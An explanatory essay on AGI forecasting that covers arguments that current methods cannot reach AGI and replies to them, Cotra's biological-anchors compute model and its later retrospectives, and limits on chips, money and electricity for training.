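The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing, and ε(n) is the required improvement on it. The engineer needs to succeed only with some probability δ(n). Both δ(n) and ε(n) may be tiny, provided they shrink no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. With n = 100 and d = 2, for example, the required improvement is one in ten thousand. If people might do two of eight possible things, guessing succeeds 25% of the time and the program needs to succeed only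 25.01% of the time.

The proof uses a reduction, which shows that a fast solution to one problem would also solve another problem already known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples that pair an n-digit string with a 0 or a 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most k digits predicts the second item perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. The argument then runs as follows:

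1. Suppose that a fast learning method M solves Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the 0s and 1s as behaviors.
3. Run M many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, then almost certainly none exists, because M would have found something better than chance.
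5. M has therefore solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so M cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that scaling up to situations of human complexity would take an "astronomical" amount of resources, and that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only looks human-like. They draw the same conclusion about single abilities such as language and reasoning.

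The reduction is sound for the problem as they formalized it, but Guerzhoy (2024) pointed out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that D changes meaning between the informal description and the proof. D is first described as the distribution of human behavior, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, and step 2 depends on that freedom. A method might learn well from human behavior and still fail on the artificial examples of Perfect-vs-Chance. The theorem therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists had known in broad terms since the 1980s.

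Guerzhoy shows the gap in the proof by replacing "human behavior" with "the labels people give to photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would then imply that image recognition is intractable, yet neural networks have done it well since 2012. The substitution also works for telling dark images from bright ones, which remains easy to learn however large the images get. This second example answers the possible defense that photographs are a small, closed problem.

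Human behavior has a great deal of structure that an arbitrary distribution lacks, and a learner can exploit it. A person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. Repairing the proof would require describing the distribution of human behavior mathematically and showing that its structure is hard to learn. Guerzhoy considers the shortcut of looking for behavior that nobody could learn, such as messages encrypted with a secret key. Such behavior exists, but failing to predict it would be weak evidence about a system's intelligence. A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favor some patterns over others. Image-recognition networks, for example, succeeded partly because their design suited natural images.

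In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) doesn't claim to prove that AGI is learnable, but he notes that arguments from intractability also rest on unproved, though widely believed, assumptions. One is that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. He also points out that physical processes on Earth produced people, which would have been an exponentially unlikely accident if producing human-level language were intractable. This is a good reason to doubt that AGI is impossible in general, but it doesn't show that today's training methods will reach it at an affordable cost, because evolution took billions of years and did not learn from records of human behavior.

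### World models

Guerzhoy sorted the best-known objections to language models by the kind of limit they imply, and found that many are about learnability. A large enough neural network could represent the missing ability, but might never learn it from a feasible amount of data.

He puts Yann LeCun's argument in this group. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2022 that intelligence requires a world model, an internal model that predicts how the world will change and what an action will do to it. LeCun thought text contains too little of this information. For example, anyone can see that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it. LeCun thought that no text explained this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it, but GPT-4 answered a question about this example correctly within a year.

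In later talks LeCun added an argument about accumulating errors. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

(1 − e)^n

With e = 1% and n = 1,000, the chance of success is about 1 in 23,000. The formula assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake. If it repairs 99% of its mistakes, the effective error rate falls to 0.01% and the chance of success rises to about 90%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do repair mistakes. Long chains of reasoning are clearly possible, since by October 2026 an OpenAI system had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours.

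LeCun's argument is stronger for physical work. AI can describe what happens to an object on a table much more easily than it can clear the table. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil predicts that by 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, so he evidently thinks it cannot yet do so reliably. This weakness matters less if the definition of AGI excludes physical labor. Although LeCun thought current methods lacked a necessary ingredient, by early 2025 he expected AGI in "several years" from a different design.

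### Abstraction from a few examples

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. To measure this, he designed the ARC puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of colored grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. Most are easy for people. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old ones helps little.

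Chollet's argument implied that larger language models would keep failing his ARC-AGI puzzles, and for four years they did. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks, but denied that it was AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He was right that making the earlier models bigger was not enough, but developers solved the problem by adding reinforcement learning to a language model, and they did so far sooner than his argument implied.

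AI still learns less efficiently than people. People master an unfamiliar video game much faster than AI does, and the interviewer and essayist Dwarkesh Patel (2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*) calls this one of the key differences between them. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on the Steam store by 2027, but it might need far more practice than a person does.

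### Learning on the job

Patel had made the most practical of these objections himself, in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated them about five out of ten. It bothered him more that they never got better. A human editor improves over months by noticing small things and learning what the audience likes, but when a session ends, a model loses what it has learned. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next student.

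He therefore expected companies to keep hiring people even for jobs in which a model could do many of the tasks. He thought AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment if progress stopped immediately. He gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does by 2032.

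Several people agreed with Patel about the problem but thought he overestimated its difficulty. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is similar to reinforcement learning. On this view, models have the right kind of mechanism but judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, and both weaknesses were already shrinking. The newsletter Interconnects called it a systems problem, arguing that a model given well-organized records of past work can adapt without any change to its weights. It expected better handling of such records in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027. Patel had already doubted this approach because a written summary leaves out much of what a person learns through practice.

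Patel still held this view in December 2025. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he noted that AI companies were paying to train models on particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that the models would not need this training if they were about to learn the way people do.

Eleven months later he expected superintelligence by 2030, and possibly in 2027. His reason, in Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, was that AI might soon match the best human researchers in AI itself and compress many years of progress into one. He still thought models lacked what he had originally said they lacked, and later that month he said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be his video editor. His date moved by years because he now expected AI to help find what was missing.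 Whether AI will speed up research that much is a separate dispute.

### The case that known methods will suffice

The argument that current methods can reach AGI starts from past progress. From about 2010 to 2025, the computation used to train leading models grew more than fourfold a year. Better algorithms also made each unit of computation about three times as effective each year, so effective compute grew roughly twelvefold a year. Over the same period, models acquired abilities that critics had said they would never have.

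By 2025 developers had four known ways to improve a model:

- train a larger network on more text
- use reinforcement learning to teach it to reason
- let it think for longer before it answers
- connect it to tools and memory so that it can carry out a task in many steps

Each of the current methods was still producing gains. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer, GPT-4 did little better than guessing in 2023, while o1 scored about 70% the following year. Optimists projected that by 2028 models would reason better than people, have expert knowledge in every field and complete projects lasting several weeks. They also thought there would be enough money, chips and electricity to sustain this pace until at least 2028.

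This case needs few new ideas, and some evidence suggests that recent progress hasn't depended on many. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data contributed more to improvement in the text-prediction stage than better designs did. Most of the gains from data came from filtering it and generating more of it artificially, which AI companies already know how to do.

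The case that current methods can reach AGI is weakest where it extrapolates from past successes to all remaining tasks. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and AI has advanced fastest in those areas. Success at running a business or editing a video is slow to judge and partly a matter of taste. Nobody has shown how far skill learned on checkable problems carries over to such tasks. Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, expects models to be superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years. But he argues in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026) that faster experiments will not make the models "dramatically different in nature".

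Many researchers had similar doubts. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report by its panel on the future of AI research, which included a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

The question did not mention dates, although people often cite this figure as evidence that AGI is far off. Someone who expected one new idea in 2027 and AGI in 2029 could still have answered "very unlikely". The question also did not define scaling. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was a new idea in 2023 and a standard part of training by 2025, so two respondents with the same expectations could have given opposite answers, depending on whether they counted it as scaling.

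### Turning a judgment of feasibility into a date

A forecaster who is unsure whether current methods suffice can give each possibility a weight, work out a curve for each, and add them up. The following weights are invented:

- 40% that current methods suffice, in which case AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the ten years from 2027 to 2036
- 40% that AGI needs one new idea, which has a 5% chance of turning up in each year that it hasn't yet done so, with AGI following at once
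- 20% that AGI will not arrive this century

If t is the number of years after the end of 2026, the probability that AGI has arrived is, for the first ten years,

F(t) = 0.4 × t/10 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.95^t)

After that the first term stays at 0.4. At the end of 2034, when t = 8, the two terms are 0.320 and 0.135, which add up to 45.5%. A year later they are 0.360 and 0.148, which add up to 50.8%, so the median is in 2035.

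Raising one weight means lowering another. The median can move a little or a lot, depending on which:

| Current methods suffice | One new idea needed | Not this century | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 2035 |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 2040 |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 2040 |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 2054 |
| 10% | 40% | 50% | After 2100 |

Moving twenty percentage points of probability from the first possibility to the second delays the median by five years, while moving them to the third delays it by nineteen. Two people who agree on every fact about current models could therefore have medians about two decades apart because one is more doubtful that AGI is possible this century.

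The yearly rate is the hardest number to defend. In 2025 Patel gave even odds of human-like learning by 2032, which corresponds to about 9.4% a year over seven years. Raising the rate from 5% to 10% moves the median from 2035 to 2034 in the table's first row, but from 2054 to 2040 in the fourth. The rate could also change over time. Patel argued in 2025 that the yearly chance of AGI would drop sharply after 2030, when spending on computation could no longer grow so fast. If the 5% rate halves after 2030, the median moves from 2035 to 2036 in the first row and from 2054 to 2077 in the fourth. His later view implies that the rate will instead rise as AI takes over the search for ideas.

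Real forecasters disagree in much the same way. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will accelerate its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029, and his median for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, gives the 2029 scenario more than 50%. Yet both agree that the difference between their probabilities is not huge.

The weights also change as years pass without AGI. Suppose it has not arrived after five years, at the end of 2031. Half of the first possibility's ten years have passed, so its weight falls from 0.40 to 0.20. The second falls to 0.4 × 0.95^5, or about 0.31, and the third stays at 0.20. Dividing each by their total of 0.71 gives new weights of about 28%, 44% and 28%. The median moves from 2035 to 2045, even if the forecaster has learned nothing else.

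## Estimating the computation AGI needs from the brain

A forecaster who thinks known methods can produce AGI still has to predict when it will arrive. One way is to estimate how much computation AGI needs and then work out when somebody could pay for it. Most such estimates start from the human brain, because it is the only general intelligence everybody agrees exists. Forecasters call these brain-based estimates biological anchors.

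### Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

Hans Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Moravec's experience with robot vision suggested that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the part of the retina that does this work. Scaling up by weight gives nearly 10^14 instructions per second. Moravec published that figure in 1998, in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* A similar calculation in his 1988 book *Mind Children* gave 10^13.

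In 1988 Moravec estimated that the computation a dollar buys grew a thousandfold every twenty years. He therefore expected a supercomputer to match the brain by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. The hardware came early, with a supercomputer reaching 10^13 operations per second in 2000 and a $700 graphics card doing so in 2017. By 2020 a card at the same price reached his higher figure of 10^14 using low-precision arithmetic. Human-level intelligence did not arrive with the hardware, and by 1999 Moravec had moved his forecast for it to about 2040.

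The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted connections instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he argued that computation per dollar was growing at an accelerating rate, by then doubling every year, and that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by about 2020. Judged by the 2020 graphics card, he was too optimistic by a factor of about 200. His best-known prediction, that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, is still open. GPT-4.5 has met Turing's own five-minute standard, but Kurzweil's 2002 bet on this prediction requires two-hour interviews.

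Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, read Kurzweil around 2000 and drew a similar conclusion. In 2009 he gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI and 2028 as his average, with a 90% chance that it would come between 2018 and 2036. He extrapolated the growth of computation and data, so his forecast does not depend on an exact figure for the brain. It looked extreme in 2009, but by late 2026 many forecasters had given similar dates.

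Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to run a finished mind, but left out the far larger amount of computation needed to produce one. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, xAI's Grok-3 was the first model in its data to take more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. A graphics card that performs 10^14 operations a second would need over 30,000 years to do that much computation.

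### How fast the brain computes

The most thorough estimate of the brain's speed is Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of his methods counts the signals that pass through synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each passes a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, and imitating the effect of one signal might take 1 to 100 FLOP:

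- Low end: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s
- High end: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

Uncertainty about the number of synapses accounts for one factor of ten, and uncertainty about how often they fire accounts for another. The remaining factor of a hundred comes from disagreement about how much of the brain's detail a program must imitate. One multiplication may be enough to capture a signal that only makes the receiving cell slightly more or less likely to fire, but if the signal's exact timing or the chemistry inside the cell affects how people think, a program has to imitate those as well.

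Carlsmith also estimated an upper limit from the brain's energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and at body temperature the laws of thermodynamics allow that much power to erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. He concluded that it is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and unlikely that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. Both conclusions assume that the right software is available.

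### The six anchors

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts how Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher there, to report on when human-level AI would arrive. Her 2020 draft, usually called Biological Anchors, became the best-known forecast of its kind. It estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

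Cotra first estimated how much computation this training would take using 2020 methods. She treated the brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough to "train" a general intelligence. Since nobody knows what should count as the brain's training, she used six answers, which Epoch AI lists in its summary of the report.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation one brain performs while growing up. At 10^15 FLOP/s for 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds, that is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra thought this was far too low, because engineered devices are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts and because such a low figure would imply that developers had probably already trained a transformative model. After adjustments, her median was about 10^28 FLOP.

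The evolution anchor counts what every nervous system has done since the first neurons appeared. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm. With 10^4 FLOP/s for the worm and about 10^16 seconds of evolution, the total is

10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP

Three neural-network anchors use the brain only to set the size of the model. Cotra assumed a model about ten times as large as the brain, to allow for inefficient design, which means about 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time in which a model takes in as much as a person does in one second, such as three or four words of text. The training requirement is then

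FLOP per subjective second × length of one example in subjective seconds × number of examples

The number of examples comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a network's size and the data it needs. The length of an example, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Reading a sentence is enough for a true-or-false question about it, while a business strategy might take a year. Cotra thought this was the most uncertain number in her report, so she considered short horizons (1 to 1,000 seconds), medium horizons (up to a million seconds, or 12 days) and long horizons (up to a billion seconds, or 32 years). With a 30-second horizon and 3 × 10^14 examples, the formula gives about 10^32 FLOP, which is her median for short horizons.

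The genome anchor assumes a model that runs at the brain's speed but has only as many adjustable weights as the human genome has bytes. The genome's three billion base pairs, at two bits each, come to 750 million bytes. A model with so few weights needs fewer training examples, but each example lasts years, because natural selection acts only on how whole lives turn out.

| Anchor | Median requirement in FLOP | Weight |
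|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, and the weights are Cotra's judgment.

### When the computation becomes affordable

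Let R be the requirement with 2020 methods. AGI, or in Cotra's case a transformative model, becomes affordable in the first year t in which

spending(t) × FLOP per dollar(t) × algorithmic gain(t) ≥ R

Spending is what a developer will pay for its largest training run. The algorithmic gain is the factor by which the computation needed for the same result has fallen since 2020. The condition covers the cost of training the system but not the cost of running it afterward.

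Cotra projected each term from 2025. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude. Spending would start at $1 billion and double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. Combining these trends with the weighted anchors gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

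A simplified case shows how much depends on the trends. Suppose that the largest affordable run is 10^27 FLOP and AGI needs 10^35, a gap of eight orders of magnitude. A doubling or halving is worth log10(2), or about 0.301 orders. If the hardware price halves every 2.5 years, spending doubles every 2 years and algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years, the gap closes each year by

0.301/2.5 + 0.301/2 + 0.301/2.5 ≈ 0.39 orders

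Closing it takes about 20 years. If training compute instead grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the yearly gain is

log10(4.5) + log10(3) ≈ 0.65 + 0.48 = 1.13 orders

and the same gap closes in about 7 years.

The slow rates are essentially Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 and amount to 2.5-fold growth a year in effective compute. The fast rates are close to what researchers have measured since 2010. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives somewhat different rates, 3.6-fold a year for the growth Cotra expected and 10.7-fold for the measured growth. These would close the gap in about 14 and 8 years respectively. The retrospective's figure for Cotra's expected growth is probably higher than 2.5-fold because she thought spending would rise unusually fast until 2025 and then slow down.

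If spending grows 2.5-fold a year as part of the 4.5-fold yearly growth in computation, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $610 billion over the seven years, about 2% of today's American GDP. This calculation does not address whether money, chips and electricity can keep up.

The same arithmetic can start from a real model. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, they became 3^5, or 243, times as efficient. Grok-3's training in early 2025 was then worth at least 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020 terms. That is already more than the lifetime anchor's median, and Grok-3 was not transformative. The other anchors' medians would fall due in these years, if nothing limits growth:

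| Anchor | Orders of magnitude left in early 2025 | Year at 0.39 orders a year | Year at 1.13 orders a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 3.6 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 4.6 | 2036 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 6.1 | 2040 | 2030 |
| Long horizon | 8.6 | 2047 | 2032 |
| Evolution | 12.6 | 2057 | 2036 |

Estimates of the computation required differ by nine orders of magnitude, which shifts the date by only eight years at the fast growth rate but by 23 years at the slow rate. The fast-rate date in the evolution row is not a serious forecast, because spending would have to grow about 24,000-fold to meet it. For the nearer anchors, however, how long fast growth lasts matters at least as much as which anchor is right.

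### Does the brain say anything about AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected estimates based on biology in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Two systems that do the same job by different means can use very different amounts of power or computation. On this view, figures for the brain, and even more so for nematodes, are irrelevant to what an artificial system needs.

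Yudkowsky also expected new ideas to abruptly change how much computation AGI needs. Airplanes were impossible to build in 1900 and ordinary by 1920, and a smooth trend in algorithmic efficiency cannot represent a change like that. He argued that if existing methods would not produce AGI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, replied that the method is meant to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. Cotra's calculation assumes crude trial and error on an enormous scale. If that would work at some price, a cleverer method could only make the date earlier, so Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* calls the evolution anchor very conservative. Training a brain-sized model on the hardest human tasks would have cost about a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than the world's wealth, but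 the trends implied that it would become affordable within the century.

This reply gives up the precise median and leaves only an upper bound, which holds only if the brute-force method would work. Lin, in a prize-winning review of Cotra's report, doubted that it would. To repeat evolution's search, a developer has to specify a range of possible designs that contains a general intelligence and that a computer can search efficiently. Nobody knows how to do that, so 10^41 FLOP might not be enough. Karnofsky accepted a related weakness. The training has to give the AI a huge number of attempts at the task that matters, and this might be too difficult to set up for a task like making scientific discoveries.

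The method is even weaker as a lower bound. If Yudkowsky is right that a different design could need far less computation than the brain, no anchor rules out an early date.

The report's technical reviewers disagreed most about the horizon length. Karnofsky suspected that Cotra had set her horizons too long, because an AI that has learned to add one good sentence to an unfinished essay can write a whole essay by repeating that step. It would not have to learn from whole essays, which take hours to write and would therefore be very long examples.

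Later progress supports him. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures how long the software tasks an AI can complete would take a skilled person. The 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten uses METR's results to test Cotra's horizons. It concludes that the short-horizon anchor was ruled out, because AI had moved from tasks of seconds to tasks of hours without becoming AGI. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do, whereas Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples used in training. Models that learned mainly by predicting the next word now complete tasks that take people a day or more. This suggests that long training examples are less necessary than she assumed, which would lower the computation AGI needs.

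### The 2022 revision and the forecasting tournament

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040, partly because of hardware. Her first estimate had used a chip that a newer one outperformed by a factor of two to three, and rental prices that large companies could undercut by a similar factor. It had also assumed that training used a third of a chip's capacity, when developers had reached about half. Correcting all three makes a dollar buy 6 to 14 times as much computation, or about one order of magnitude more. At 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, that explains only two or three years of the shift. Most of the rest came from changes in her judgment. She now thought that AI able to automate research would be transformative enough, and that training on short examples was more likely to suffice. She had also become less confident that anyone would pay for a $1 billion training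 run by 2025, which pushed her forecast later.

That same year the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risks, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. About 31 of the superforecasters answered questions resembling the inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* uses their median answers in that model.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
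|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Time for the hardware price to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The superforecasters' inputs moved the model's median to about 2090. Their starting point was about 150 times lower than Cotra's, and their trends closed the gap by only 0.30 orders of magnitude a year. The slow growth in spending made the largest difference. Many superforecasters estimated the current cost of a training run and multiplied it by a modest factor, while Cotra asked what a company would pay if it thought it could build a transformative model.

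The two sets of answers are not strictly comparable. The tournament asked about retail chip prices, although large companies pay less, and about efficiency at classifying images, which may improve faster than efficiency at general tasks. Even so, the superforecasters' $35 million was already too low in 2023, a year before the date they were forecasting. Cotra's figures for 2025 were too high. Multiplying her $1 billion by her FLOP per dollar gives 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, but Grok-3 had only just become the first known model to pass 10^26. The superforecasters were closer than Cotra on algorithms. Epoch AI estimated in December 2022 that the computation required had been halving every nine months, faster than either forecast.

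Most superforecasters did not believe in the model. It gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when run with their own inputs, but they gave 3.75% when asked directly. The direct question was about world economic growth above 15% a year, which is a demanding test. They gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070.

### Which inputs were wrong

Retrospectives in 2025 and 2026 compared Cotra's model with several more years of measurements. In 2025, John Crox tested Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to that model, in which AI also speeds up research. Astral Codex Ten reports that Crox replaced the old growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements and got a date of about 2030.

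The new growth rates alone moved Davidson's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's estimate that AI in 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the work in AI research, which implied that full automation needed much less computation than Davidson had assumed. Unlike the growth rates, which can be measured, the 2.5% was a judgment from limited evidence.

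The 2026 retrospective attributed most of the error to Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the measured gain was about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, that gap accounts for roughly three-quarters of the difference between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly accurate.

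Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that by 2019 it took 44 times less, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but have no transformative model to practice on. Her adjustment explains only about a third of the error. Even a 16-month halving time means a gain of about 68% a year, well short of 200%. By 2019, classifying images at AlexNet's level was an easy task with few improvements left to find, while the hardest tasks had many more.

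She had acknowledged the weakness, writing of the model's four main components that "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". At the time, a blogger known as nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would continue. He also mentioned the thinly researched algorithm forecast, which turned out to be the important problem.

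Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, found a more general fault in Cotra's model, which used a range of values for the computation AGI needs but single values for the growth rates. In the eight-order example, a forecaster who thinks growth of 0.39 and 1.13 orders of magnitude a year equally likely should expect AGI to become affordable in either 20 or 7 years. Averaging the rates to 0.76 gives 10.5 years and omits that spread. With uncertain growth rates, the model would have put more probability on dates before 2030 than the 8% it did.

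The retrospective defends the anchors by claiming that the very high and very low ones roughly cancel, and that keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the median. If so, dropping the nematodes would change the forecast little, but that is no reason to have included them. The retrospective also claims that the sudden change of method Yudkowsky expected has not happened, though he was right to expect AGI sooner than 2050. His defenders think reasoning models are the kind of change he meant, because Cotra counted only the computation used in training and not what a model uses to produce each answer.

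A recalculated date of 2030 matches what many forecasters now believe, but their forecasts haven't been tested either. The retrospectives show that Cotra misjudged the growth of effective compute, but they can't confirm that a transformative model needs about 3 × 10^34 FLOP, because nobody has trained one.

### Cotra's later forecasts

Cotra now works at METR and no longer bases her forecasts on the brain. In January 2026 she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI had a 10% chance of doing nearly all AI research by the end of the year, and a 5% chance of beating the best human expert in every field at comparable cost. In an interview 80,000 Hours published the next month, she said she expected AI to become better than any expert at all remote work "probably in the early 2030s".

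By March, some of Cotra's January forecasts already looked too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) kept her 10% probability of automated AI research in 2026 but said she could no longer point to a solid trend that ruled it out. She thought it much more likely within three to five years.

Cotra's view shifted again in November, after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. METR found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and that AI's contribution was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called the report the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within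 a year.

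## Whether chips, money and electricity can keep growing

How soon AGI becomes affordable depends on how long training compute can keep growing at its recent pace of fourfold a year. Ten more years at that pace would make it a million times larger, and developers would need enough chips, money and electricity to support it.

### Epoch AI's assessment in 2024

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024, was the first thorough attempt to identify what would stop this growth. The researchers assumed training runs of two to nine months and estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. They measured chip supply in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time.

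| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, many American sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is the delay built into training. The computation for each update to a model has to pass through all the network's layers in order and back again. More chips let a developer process more examples per update, but beyond a certain number extra examples add little, so a larger model needs more updates, one after another.

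Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to run short first, then chips.

The estimate for power started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Its training used 16,000 H100s, each of which needed 1,700 watts including its share of cooling and networking, or 27 megawatts (MW) in all. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power by a factor of 24:

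27 MW × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5.6 GW

Epoch AI thought American data center capacity could grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary internet services and cloud computing would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the company with the largest share had a third of that and put 80% of it into one training run, the run would get about 8 GW, slightly more than it would need.

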